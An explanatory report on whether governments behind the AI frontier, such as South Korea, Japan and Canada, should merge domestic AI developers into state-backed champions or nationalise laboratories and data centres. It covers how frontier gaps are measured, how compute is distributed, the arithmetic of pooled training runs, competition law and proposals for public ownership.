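# State-backed AI champions and data-centre nationalisation in countries behind the AI frontier

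## The frontier gap and what a government can do about it

A national champion is a firm that a government favours with money, orders or protection so that it can compete abroad. Nationalisation is the transfer of a firm or facility to state ownership, by purchase or compulsion. Governments have long used both in industries such as aircraft and computers, and several are now considering them for artificial intelligence because the strongest models come from a few American companies. The current cases are in South Korea, Japan, China and France, along with the merger of Canada's Cohere with Germany's Aleph Alpha.

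A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose capability is at or near the best that exists at the time. As developers release better models, a model at the frontier in December can be well behind it by summer. A country's frontier gap is how far its best model trails the world's best, measured in months or in points on a common test.

### What a frontier model needs

An AI developer first needs chips. It trains a model by running huge amounts of text, code and other data through thousands of these specialised processors, which adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its output is good. The same kind of chip then runs the finished model for users. The processing power used for both training and running models is usually called compute. The chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and demand exceeds supply, according to *Topic Overview* (2026) by Epoch AI,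 a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. Stanford HAI (2026), the university's AI institute, reports that one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe's AI chips will need 21 gigawatts of electricity by 2031, roughly the output of twenty large nuclear reactors. Those chips would provide only about 5% of the world's AI compute.

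Data is the input a latecomer can improve most with little money. Stanford HAI cites OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a small model that roughly equals xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with almost ninety times fewer parameters, because its developers carefully pruned and selected their training data. That work requires skilled people, who can leave. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a Cairo Review essay on state control in the two leading countries, warns that a nationalised laboratory could lose its best researchers and fall behind even with privileged access to state compute.

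Epoch AI estimates that capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year worldwide. A developer with a leading model sells more of it and uses the revenue to buy more chips, which train the next model. OpenAI and Anthropic have used their revenue and funding to expand their compute faster than the world's total compute has grown. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as those two companies do, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

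China also faces US export controls, which limit the chips it can buy and the equipment it can use to make them. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as the American firm Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Richer countries that are friendlier to the US can usually buy Nvidia's chips, but they lack a developer with enough sales to pay for so many.

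### Measuring the gap

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, measures the ability of AI models with a method borrowed from exam marking. It gives each model an ability score θ and each test question a difficulty score δ, and the chance that the model answers correctly is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). When the two scores are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. CAISI (2026) fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), and gave equal weight to cyber skills, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

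On the resulting scale, a model that scores 400 points higher has ten times the odds of solving a given task. In April 2026 DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model that CAISI had tested, scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. If DeepSeek's model solves a given task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 14 times in 15. The gap in months is based on release dates. DeepSeek V4 performed much like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

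That last step can distort the estimate, because models are released at intervals and two of them rarely have the same score. Matching the trailing model to the next American model above it understates the gap, and matching it to the next one below overstates it. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to draw a smooth line through each country's releases and compare the lines.

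The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 two months after DeepSeek V4. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated its overall capability level with that of GPT-5.2, an American model released in December 2025, which implies a lag of about six months. On cyber skills alone, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, which implies a lag of about four months.

Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, caused considerable alarm in America but does not seem to have broken this pattern. The blogger thezvi reports in *On Kimi K3* that the model's preliminary, unofficial score fell exactly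 on the existing Chinese trend line.

A gap in index points can be converted into months only if the frontier advances at a steady pace. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering. At that rate, seven months is worth about eight points. But Epoch AI also finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for others to run and adapt, have trailed the best closed ones by eight points and only four months. That implies a pace of 24 points a year. Either the frontier has sped up or the average gaps in points and months do not quite match. If the frontier has sped up, a country can stay the same number of months behind and still fall further behind in points.

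Percentages are the least useful way to express the frontier gap. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April, from Stanford's annual AI Index, that the top American and Chinese models were 2.7% apart. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% and called it the lowest on record, which can hardly be true if both figures use the same measure. Two models seven months apart may differ by only 3%, since on an easy test every model scores in the nineties.

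The 2026 measurements put China four to eight months behind. The lag may be growing again. In late November, Ahmed (2026) estimated it at up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, citing export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's output).

The evidence for Europe, South Korea and Japan is thinner, because the CAISI and Epoch lags quoted above compare China with the United States. CAISI judged the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release. If that is right, any open-weight model from Europe, South Korea or Japan was at least six months behind the frontier in June 2026, and most likely more. If Epoch is correct that the frontier models were all American, closed models from those places were behind too, though by an unknown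 amount.

Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) treats Mistral, a French company, as Europe's best contender. For Japan it lists Preferred Networks, whose PLaMo model comes in versions for finance, healthcare and manufacturing, and Rakuten, whose model is mainly for Japanese speakers. A third Japanese developer, Sakana AI, says its Fugu Ultra can equal Anthropic's Mythos, one of the strongest American models, but it does so by using the American laboratories' models as interchangeable parts. A test of the finished product therefore cannot settle whether its score should count as Japanese.

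### What the measures leave out

CAISI's eight-month figure compares publicly released models, so its largest omission is whatever the leading laboratories have not released. According to The Cairo Review, Anthropic judged Mythos too dangerous for general release and gave it only to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software. CAISI did test a preview version. On ExploitBench, where a model must turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine into working attacks, Mythos Preview earned 57% of the available points, while the better of two publicly available American models earned 41% and GLM-5.2 earned 21%. The gap between public models is therefore a minimum estimate of the full gap, unless the laboratories that are behind are holding back just as much.

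The choice of test matters nearly as much. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 beat Mythos Preview by 98% to 95% on one set of school mathematics problems. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which the model rewrites a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview 80%. Developers prefer to report the tests on which their models do well. DeepSeek's own selection put V4 about two months behind, while CAISI, which had fixed its list of tests in advance, put it eight months behind. Epoch's average of seven months is close to CAISI's figure and comes from outside government, which matters because readers might otherwise discount CAISI as part of one of the two competing governments. Kimi K3 has good general scores but performed significantly below the newest American models on cyber tasks in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint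 test by CAISI and the British government's AI Security Institute.

A lag in months also doesn't show how much of a country's capability is its own. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) split Chinese capability into a part built on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through means such as smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. They think distillation may matter a great deal, but Dean Ball of OpenAI told Axios that Kimi K3 was too good for distillation to explain. The dispute matters for government policy because a country that stays within seven months of the frontier by copying could fall much further behind once the leaders stop it from copying.

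### Where the compute is

In the most recent estimate of how AI compute is distributed worldwide, dated 27 October 2026, Epoch AI uses customs records and domestic production figures to calculate that 72% of the compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips China makes itself. The remaining 18% or so is spread across all other countries, including those in Europe, Japan, South Korea, India and the Gulf states.

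Other counts differ in detail. An earlier one by Epoch AI, for May 2025, covered large chip clusters and put the US share at about three-quarters and China's at 15%, with marginal shares for Germany, Japan and France. Europe 2031 cites a Chinese share of around 11%, but measures it in electrical power, which raises the share of a country whose chips are less efficient. Smuggling makes any Chinese figure uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s had reached China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute.

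World capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. At that rate, a country that adds nothing for a year loses more than two-thirds of its share.

Ownership of compute matters as well as location. Epoch AI estimates that five American hyperscalers, the companies that run very large cloud data centres, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. They are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, and they build abroad as well as at home. A count by location would therefore include an American company's chips near Frankfurt in Germany's total.

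### The instruments

A government that wants to narrow the gap can act on the developers, on the data centres or on both. Bringing rival developers, or their staff and chips, into one organisation is consolidation, and a government can get there by merger, by joint venture or simply by funding one firm and not the others. For developers the instruments run, from least state control to most:

1. A grant gives a developer money or computing time and leaves its owners in charge.
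2. A state stake gives the government or its fund some of the shares, with or without votes.
3. A joint venture has rival developers set up a shared company, sometimes with the state as a partner, while each stays in business on its own.
4. A merger turns rival developers into one company, at the government's urging or with its money.
5. Full ownership puts all the shares in the state's hands.

For data centres the order is this:

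1. Public construction means that the state pays for a new data centre and owns it.
2. Directed allocation means that the government decides who may use a data centre's capacity, whoever owns the building.
3. Requisition is temporary compulsory use of a private data centre, usually in an emergency.
4. Nationalisation makes a private data centre state property for good, by purchase or by compulsion.

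The second list ranks options by how much they intrude on private owners. Public construction ranks lowest because it takes nothing from them, although the state ends up owning everything it builds.

### Owning and controlling

A state can control a firm without owning shares in it, and the United States has already done a good deal of this. In 2023 the Biden administration used the 1950 Defense Production Act to make developers report safety tests and large chip clusters. In 2026 the Trump administration set up a voluntary channel for laboratories to give officials access to new models up to 30 days before release, and it temporarily restricted access to one of Anthropic's models. The Cairo Review expects this kind of pressure to grow in stages, from reporting duties to conditions on release to government priority over chips and power, with seizure only if these measures fail or there is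 a crisis.

China starts with more state control over AI. Its government registers models, allocates compute, sets standards and buys on a vast scale, so it can make a private laboratory behave like a national asset "without changing the nameplate on the door", in the words of an essay in The Cairo Review. The essay's forecasts are one commentator's judgement, but the measures it describes show that a country with no nationalised laboratory may still have a good deal of state control.

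A government can also own AI assets without controlling them. The simplest example is a state stake without voting rights. A more expensive example is a state-owned data centre full of Nvidia chips, where the government owns the building and the machines but depends on a foreign designer, a Taiwanese factory and an American export licence for the next generation. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements and records where each country stands. Swiss-headquartered companies hold nine recorded positions, but Switzerland hosts production in only one. Vietnam's companies hold one, and the country hosts production in four. Liu and Turobov note that neither a company's headquarters nor local production establishes government control by itself.

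Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out, so a government that buys a developer may get its models, its staff (if they stay) and a rental contract for someone else's data centre. Seizing a data centre would give the government chips but no model.

### Four positions, five questions

Some people want the government to merge domestic developers into one champion, so that rivals no longer split the country's small supply of chips and researchers. Others want the state to own the laboratories and data centres. Others would keep several competing firms and give more support to those with the best results. Some would pool money, chips and models with partners abroad instead of pursuing a purely national project, at the risk that a partner later restricts access.

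Supporters and critics of consolidation disagree about whether concentrating resources closes the gap at all. If the shortage is one of chips and revenue, merging two firms that lack both produces a firm with more staff but the same shortage. The two sides also draw opposite lessons from the history of computers, chips and aircraft about whether national champions catch up. Anyone who favours state ownership has to answer two further questions: whether governments use the computing they run well, and how much it would cost to take over private data centres, including the investment that owners would then withhold. The last question is how consolidation affects safety and the control of power. A single developer has no domestic rival to race against and is easier to inspect, but whoever directs it would hold the country's most capable AI with no domestic check on them.

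## The case for merging domestic developers into one champion

South Korea's government began by making its developers compete for state support. A year later, the contest's best model scored 47 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 63 for the leading American model, according to Money Today's *Second round of the extended match*. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister who runs the project, then argued for pooling resources. In Nam (2026), *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, he describes a choice between giving more chips to rival firms and deciding to "pool all available resources and concentrate them to close the gap". The competing companies told the ministry that they could not reach the frontier without pooling. They stood to gain from saying so, since the pooled project has far more funding, but they also know their own needs best.

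In Japan, the argument for a single champion is that AI research is fragmented. SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda lead Noetra, a company backed by government money. Its president, Hironobu Tamba, says it aims to unite this research and offer the world a third option besides American and Chinese systems, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (2026). In Stan (2026), *Noetra’s CEO calls his robot AI startup a ‘last chance’ for Japan*, Tamba, who previously worked on language models at SoftBank, calls Noetra Japan's last chance to count in the next wave of AI.

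Both governments also worry about losing access to American models. *Europe races to close AI gap with the US* (Kaufmann, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic, on US government orders, announced that it would cut off all foreign users from its two best models. Ha Jung-woo, a senior AI adviser to South Korea's president, warns in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (Nam, 2026) that such controls could return at any time. In Asia Times, Tamba describes a factory whose production line stops because a foreign law has changed and the AI that controls the line no longer works. These fears are a reason to have a domestic model, and to have only one domestic developer if the country can't afford two good ones.

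European advocates have mostly stopped short of calling for mergers. The industry association Bitkom and the German research centre DFKI, both of which Kaufmann quotes, want more capital, more data centres and a less fragmented market. Neither asks governments to merge rivals into Mistral, the company usually mentioned as a European champion. The explicit case for consolidation therefore comes mainly from Korea and Japan.

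### The arithmetic of one large run

Training a model is a fixed cost, so a developer pays the same $500 million for a training run whether ten thousand or ten million people use the model. Two developers that train similar models either spend twice as much in total as one would, or split the same budget and each settle for a run half the size.

The size of a run is the number of arithmetic operations that the chips perform during it:

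C = N × P × U × T

Here N is the number of chips, P is each chip's peak number of operations per second, U is utilisation (the fraction of that peak the chips achieve) and T is the length of the run in seconds.

Suppose a country has 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's B200 in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers often use for training. If one developer has all the chips and runs them at 40% utilisation for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), it can perform about 6.9 × 10²⁵ operations.

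A one-gigawatt data centre is about the size of Colossus 2, the world's largest. *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) puts the power draw of 768 B200s at under 2 megawatts, so a gigawatt would run at least 384,000 of them.

| Who holds the chips | Chips | Operations in 100 days | How many times larger the gigawatt run is |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | 10,000 | 6.9 × 10²⁵ | 38 |
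| Each of two developers | 5,000 | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 77 |
| Each of five developers | 2,000 | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 192 |
| A one-gigawatt cluster | 384,000 | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 1 |

Merging five teams multiplies the compute available for their largest training run by five. By a common rule of thumb, a developer should split extra compute equally between a bigger model and more training data, so five times the compute is enough to train a model about 2.2 times as large on 2.2 times as much text. That is a real gain, but the gigawatt cluster still has 38 times as much compute as the merged developer.

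In practice the gain is a little under fivefold, because large clusters lose more time to failed chips and to communication between chips. If utilisation falls from 40% to 35%, the merged run is 4.4 times the size of a single team's.

A small team could make up the difference by training for longer, but it would need 500 days. World AI capacity has been growing 3.3-fold a year, which is about fivefold in 500 days, so by the time the team finished, everyone else's training runs would be about five times larger.

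South Korea has spread its existing state-owned chips much more thinly than in this example. The government allocated 10,104 of them to 215 projects, according to Telecompaper's *Half of South Korea's government-backed GPUs remain unused*. That is an average of 47 chips per project, enough to adapt an existing model but far too few to train a large one.

The arithmetic is a clearer argument for pooling chips than for merging firms. Five separate companies could take turns on the same 10,000 chips and each get a full-sized run every 500 days. That is a long wait, though, and each company would still need its own staff and data.

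### People, data and bargaining power

Before a large training run, researchers do many smaller ones to choose the model's design, the mixture of training data and the settings. Five rival teams will duplicate much of this work because none of them publishes its failures. A merged team does it once and can assign the spare researchers to other problems. This matters most where skilled researchers are scarce. According to Kan and colleagues, South Korea offered each of its five chosen teams about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from overseas, and only Upstage accepted. If the others declined because they had no good candidates abroad, the country has to rely mostly on the researchers it already has.

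Data is also expensive to buy but costs little to copy. The Korean government spent about $45 million on books, news articles, broadcasts and other material for all the teams to share. It also gave each team about $2 million to buy its own data, and some of those purchases may have overlapped. But the shared purchase shows that a government can avoid much duplication without merging the developers.

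A single developer can also place bigger orders for chips and electricity. South Korea plans to spend 3.9 trillion won on 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. That is about $290,000 a chip, so the budget presumably also covers servers, networking and other equipment. Even a small discount on an order that size would save a lot of money, but Nvidia has larger customers. The Korean conglomerate SK Group has committed to two gigawatts of Nvidia's Rubin systems. Kan and colleagues think such close ties help a country get the newest chips, though they note that the public announcement doesn't guarantee volumes or preferential allocation. It is plausible that a national champion would get better terms, but the claim rests more on general reasoning about large buyers than on published prices.

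Customers may do some of the consolidating anyway. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, expects Korean companies and public institutions to abandon the country's second-best models once a better domestic one exists, and therefore doubts that the government needs to keep funding the weaker programme (Lee 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). If that is right, funding the runners-up produces models that few people use and leaves the winner with less to spend on its next one.

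### Ways to consolidate

The most complete method is an agreed merger, as between Cohere and Aleph Alpha. The owners of both companies exchange their shares for shares in the combined company, which gets all the staff, chips, customers and debts. A single management can then move people and chips wherever they are most useful. But a merger is hard to undo, and the owners have to agree on what each company is worth, which is difficult when both have ambitious plans but little revenue.

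Owners give up less in a joint venture than in a merger. Noetra has investments from 44 companies and organisations, including rival developers such as Fujitsu, Rakuten, Preferred Networks and Sakana AI. Its research staff are mainly engineers seconded from some of these firms and from AIST, a state research institute, according to NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026). Seconded engineers work for the venture but remain employees of their original organisation. The parent companies can still compete in everything else. But they also decide which engineers to lend, and they may prefer to keep the best ones. South Korea is considering a similar arrangement, a special purpose company in which the state would own shares and private partners would have to match its investment.

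An elimination contest consolidates in stages. South Korea's began with 15 groups of companies and chose five in August 2025. The plan was to judge them about every six months, drop the weakest and give its share of the support to the rest until two remained. Benchmarks counted for 40% of the score, expert review for 35% and user tests for 25%. Eliminating companies in stages lets a government see some results before it commits most of the money. But a contest concentrates only the state's support, and the losing companies' researchers don't automatically move to the winners. The losing companies may also struggle to attract customers and investors, and Ryu now acknowledges that elimination left a stigma.

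Finally, a government can fund one entity and leave everyone else to decide whether to join it. Japan came close to announcing this in advance. *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」の公募要領* (NEDO, 2026), an open call for bids from the state research agency NEDO, allowed a single proposal to request up to 383.4 billion yen for the first year. The programme's entire budget for that year was 387.3 billion yen, enough for only one bid of that size. NEDO also refused partial bids, so a company that was good at only one part of the work had about four weeks to find partners for the rest. Noetra won, with AIST as its partner.

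Japan's method has a safeguard that an ordinary merger lacks. NEDO will own the intellectual property in the main model because it wants companies across Japan to use the model as shared infrastructure. Noetra can't simply keep the result for itself or its shareholders. This way, a country could have one developer of the base model and many competing firms building products on it.

### What competition law allows

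Merger review is a limited obstacle for AI developers because many young ones are too small to fall under the European Union's merger rules. The European Commission normally reviews a merger only if the companies have combined worldwide sales above €5 billion and at least two of them each have EU sales above €250 million, or if the deal meets a second test with lower limits. National authorities may still review smaller deals under their own rules. In Germany, a price above €400 million can be enough to require approval even when the company being bought has little revenue.

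A merger that does reach the Commission must not significantly impede effective competition. Under this test, the Commission blocked the merger of the train makers Siemens and Alstom in 2019, although the French and German governments wanted a European champion to compete with China's CRRC. It found that customers would have too few alternatives for signalling systems and very fast trains. Two European AI developers would have a better case, because their customers can already buy American and Chinese models. Approval is easier the further behind the two firms are, because their combined market share is smaller.

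That could change if a government bars foreign models from public contracts. The authority might then treat sales to the public sector as a separate market, in which the merged company has most of the business.

South Korea and Japan also review mergers for harm to competition. Korean law makes exceptions for mergers whose efficiency gains outweigh the harm and for those that rescue a failing firm. Japan's Fair Trade Commission generally accepts joint research between competitors whose combined share of the relevant market is 20% or less. The EU has a comparable exemption for research agreements, with a limit of 25%. These rules don't allow the partners to fix prices or divide up customers, so the parent companies of a joint venture have to avoid discussing their other business at its meetings.

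State aid is the harder problem in Europe. EU law generally prohibits a government from favouring particular companies with public money if this distorts competition and affects trade between member states. Smaller research grants can be exempt, but a government that wants to give one developer billions must usually notify the Commission and wait for its approval. It has to show that the aid is necessary and no larger than needed, and that the benefits outweigh the damage to competitors. Buying shares on terms that a private investor would accept doesn't count as aid, but this is of limited use for a developer that private investors have already declined to fund on such terms.

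The EU can approve very large subsidies for Important Projects of Common European Interest, which normally involve at least four member states and must benefit companies beyond those that receive the money. This makes it easier to fund a broad European consortium than one national champion. Neither South Korea nor Japan has a comparable system of advance approval, so a programme like Japan's, which gives nearly all the money to a single winner, would be much harder to set up in France or Germany.

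### What the case assumes

The case for a merger depends on lack of scale being what holds developers back most. NEDO assumes so in its *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」基本計画*, where it says that a competitive model needs so many chips that a private Japanese company would struggle to pay for them alone. But the Korean model that scored 47 came from Motif, a company with fewer than 30 people and 768 B200 chips. Motif beat three larger competitors on benchmarks, although Kan and colleagues estimate that it spent only about $15 million on compute, including experiments. Within South Korea, then, the amount of compute did not decide which model was best. Scale might explain Motif's remaining 16-point deficit to the American leader, though a single case can't establish that. The argument is also weakened by the fact that only about half of South Korea's 10,104 state chips were in use in September,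 since buying more chips won't fix whatever keeps the existing ones idle.

The scale a developer needs depends on its goal. South Korea wants to compete with the best Chinese open-weight models, which are themselves months behind the frontier. Japan's ministry of economy, trade and industry (METI) starts with a lower goal. In *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業 効果検証シナリオ（初版）* (2026), it aims first to match the basic performance of the open models that Japanese companies commonly use, and then to specialise in robots and factories. A merged developer could achieve either country's goal without narrowing the gap with the frontier. The arithmetic above makes these goals much easier to defend than a promise to match OpenAI.

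The case also assumes that the merged teams can work together. This is difficult partly because a large training run needs chips that can exchange data very quickly, and five companies' chips may be in five different cities. Both governments plan to buy new chips for a shared cluster, but Noetra does not expect its 27,500 Rubin chips to be running until June 2028. By then, at the recent rate of growth, the world will have about seven times as much AI compute as it had in October 2026.

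People may be harder to combine than chips. Seconded engineers have careers to return to and may hesitate to share their best ideas with their employers' rivals. Partly to address this, NEDO's selection criteria require bidders to show who makes the decisions and who reports to whom. Noetra also needs to combine its shareholders' industrial data without exposing their trade secrets to one another.

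Last, the state has to choose well, and the Korean contest is not encouraging. In August the judges eliminated Motif, the company with the best benchmark results. Kan and colleagues call the decision baffling and object that users knew whose model they were testing and that the expert criteria favoured large companies. The decision is partly defensible, because benchmarks are a poor guide to whether people find a model useful and Motif came last with users. But a government that can't tell which of four companies is best should hesitate before backing only one.

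The government also changed its mind about the contest within about a year. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon said its evaluation system was behind global standards, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). Officials explained that American and Chinese models had improved too quickly for the original plan. The lawmaker Han Dong-hoon replied that those models were already improving when the government made the plan. A mistake like this wastes some money and time when a country has several developers, but if it has only one, the whole national effort goes the wrong way until somebody notices. Japan will have outside experts review Noetra every year, and they can recommend stopping the project, but by then there may be no other Japanese developer of similar size to take over.

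## The case for state ownership of laboratories and data centres

A merged champion still belongs to its shareholders, who can sell it to foreign buyers or close it when it loses money. Some writers therefore want the state to own AI laboratories, data centres or both. They argue that AI is a public good, that private developers may go bankrupt, that national security requires public computing, or that an emergency is coming. Most of them are writing about American companies, and only the arguments for Canada and Britain concern countries behind the frontier.

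### AI as a public good

In May 2026 two economists, Taimur Baig of the Singapore bank DBS and Anthony Annett, formerly of the International Monetary Fund, called for nationalising parts of the AI industry. Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, summarises their case before disagreeing with it. Baig and Annett worry that someone could use an advanced model to attack a power grid or design a deadly pathogen. They think AI may deserve treatment similar to that of nuclear technology, which can produce both energy and weapons and which states control closely. They also fear that a handful of firms will turn their wealth into political power. They want citizens to receive a dividend because public money paid for decades of AI research and the public produced much of the training data.

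Khanna replies that guards can protect a uranium plant, but AI is code and know-how that has already spread to millions of laptops. He accepts that the nuclear analogy partly holds for the most capable models, though he expects state-run laboratories to make slower progress. He thinks governments can handle the risks from chips and data centres with export controls and testing standards. He sees the weakest case for nationalising the thousands of small firms that build applications.

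The safety argument for nationalisation is weaker in a country behind the frontier, because the most dangerous models are American and the government of Singapore or France can't nationalise them. If it bought its own less capable laboratory, OpenAI and Anthropic would be as powerful as before. The argument does eventually apply to such a country, because its best model may be as dangerous in a year or two as the American ones are today.

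In *Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI*, the technology academics Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue that Canada, which is behind the AI frontier, should have universities and public agencies build and run a Canadian model as public infrastructure, like roads or water. Elected politicians could then oversee decisions that companies now make in private, such as how to treat copyrighted training data and whether the police may use the model. Despite the title, they don't ask Canada to take over any company. The money for the model would come from the C$2 billion the government is already spending on AI computing over five years.

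Schneier and Sanders give the example of Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model that two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. It cost a tiny fraction of what the big laboratories spend and is free for anyone to use. Schneier and Sanders put it a year or two behind the leading commercial models but call it "more than adequate for the vast majority of applications".

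That is plausible for tutoring or hospital paperwork, but much less so for cyber defence, where the attacker may have a better model. A lag of a year or two is also long, given that the best Chinese models trail by an average of seven months. Canada's C$2 billion budget wouldn't shorten that lag much. It would buy about 5,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips at the price South Korea expects to pay for them and the equipment around them.

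Canadians can also download Apertus, or a stronger Chinese model, for free. A Canadian public model would add control over the training data and the rules of use. An essay on the OECD's AI policy site argues that public AI should reduce dependence on commercial systems rather than try to compete with them. This is the most defensible version of the public-good case, but it means giving up on closing the gap with the frontier.

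### State stakes and the American talks

A proposal similar to Baig and Annett's dividend has been made in the United States. In April 2026 OpenAI called for a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth AI brings, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit*. On 5 June President Trump said that the federal government might take shares in leading AI companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). The administration was reportedly already in talks with OpenAI, but Chen's *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake* (2026) notes that the two sides had not settled the details.

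The proposed stakes varied widely in size. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested 5%. Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, wanted 50% of each of the big AI companies, according to Newswav's *Will AI become a public utility?*. In 2025 Anthropic had endorsed ideas similar to OpenAI's fund, but PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported in early July that Anthropic had not talked to the White House about a government stake in the company.

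Politicians who agreed on little else took public ownership of AI seriously in the summer of 2026. But a 5% stake would give the government some income and hardly any control. It is also a better deal for the United States than for a country behind the frontier, whose AI companies have far smaller sales.

India may try a form of state ownership that suits a country with a weaker position in AI. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, cites reports that the Indian government could take a small stake in the developer Sarvam AI in return for the public support it has received. Taxpayers would then gain something if the company succeeded.

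The Star's opinion article *Why government-owned artificial intelligence is a terrible idea* (2026) calls the American plan dangerous. Kalash is more sympathetic but sees a conflict of interest, because a government that owns part of an AI company may hesitate to investigate it, hold it liable for harm or break it up. He would put the shares in a separate fund with few or no votes, and keep them away from any ministry that regulates or buys AI. The conflict would be worse in a country with only one serious domestic developer, where the government would be its part-owner, regulator and main customer.

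### Rescuing developers that fail

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) propose full state ownership of the two companies, but only if they fail. They think the companies could fail because a model is expensive to train and loses most of its value within months, when a better one appears. Customers can also switch to Chinese and other open-weight models that are free and only a few months behind.

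If the companies collapsed, Schneier and Sanders would split each of them in two. The researchers would work in something like a national laboratory, supervised by Congress. The computing would become a utility like water or electricity, with local or regional owners and regulated prices. The public laboratories could also stop training rival models at ever larger scale and do only the training runs that seemed worth their cost. Investors and executives would get no large payouts, and researchers would earn civil-service pay.

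Pay is the weakest part of the plan. Schneier and Sanders acknowledge that much of the companies' value lies in their talented staff, and they accept that anyone unhappy with a government salary will leave. After a crash, fewer private laboratories might be hiring, but Google could still use its other revenue to recruit these people, and foreign laboratories could recruit them too. The American government might end up with outdated models and few of the people who know how to build new ones.

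It is also unclear how much the public would lose if the companies closed. If the free models are nearly as good, most users could switch to them. The case for a rescue is stronger if the developers of free models rely on copying the leaders, because the closures would then slow progress everywhere. Neither company had failed by December 2026.

The essay is about the United States, but a country behind the frontier is more likely to face the choice of whether to buy a failing AI developer, because its developers earn less. The price may also be low, and France recently set a related precedent by buying the supercomputer maker Bull from the struggling technology group Atos. But a state that bought a failed AI developer would get a model that would soon be out of date, and would have to keep paying for new training runs.

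Kalash opposes automatic rescues and suggests that the government bargain for protection earlier, when a company first asks for public money or computing power. The government could require the company to keep essential public services running and to deposit its safety documents and vital parts of its model with a third party. A hospital could then keep using the model if the company went bankrupt, without the state having to buy the company.

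### Public computing for national security

The security argument starts from the danger of depending on a few suppliers. Sitaraman and Pascal (2024), in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, want the US government to build its own data centres, train its own models and hire the staff to run them. They would leave existing companies in private hands and regulate them like utilities. A cloud provider might not be allowed to own a model developer, for example, just as American law once stopped railways from owning the coal companies whose coal they carried. They argue mainly against the belief that America should rely on lightly regulated national champions.

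Advocates of state ownership argue that a government with only one or two suppliers has to accept their prices, and that a supplier could withhold its product over a political disagreement. They cite Elon Musk, whose control of the Starlink satellite network gave him influence over the war in Ukraine. State ownership could also help government experts judge contractors' bids and let safety researchers build and test frontier models on public machines. Existing American programmes don't provide independence from suppliers. The National AI Research Resource, which offers academics computing time, depends on the big AI firms to contribute much of it.

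A commentary in Fortune (2026) made a similar case in April, arguing that America builds its own ships and designs its own weapons, and that AI should be no different. But private shipyards build the US Navy's ships, so the comparison supports close government contracting at least as well as it supports state ownership.

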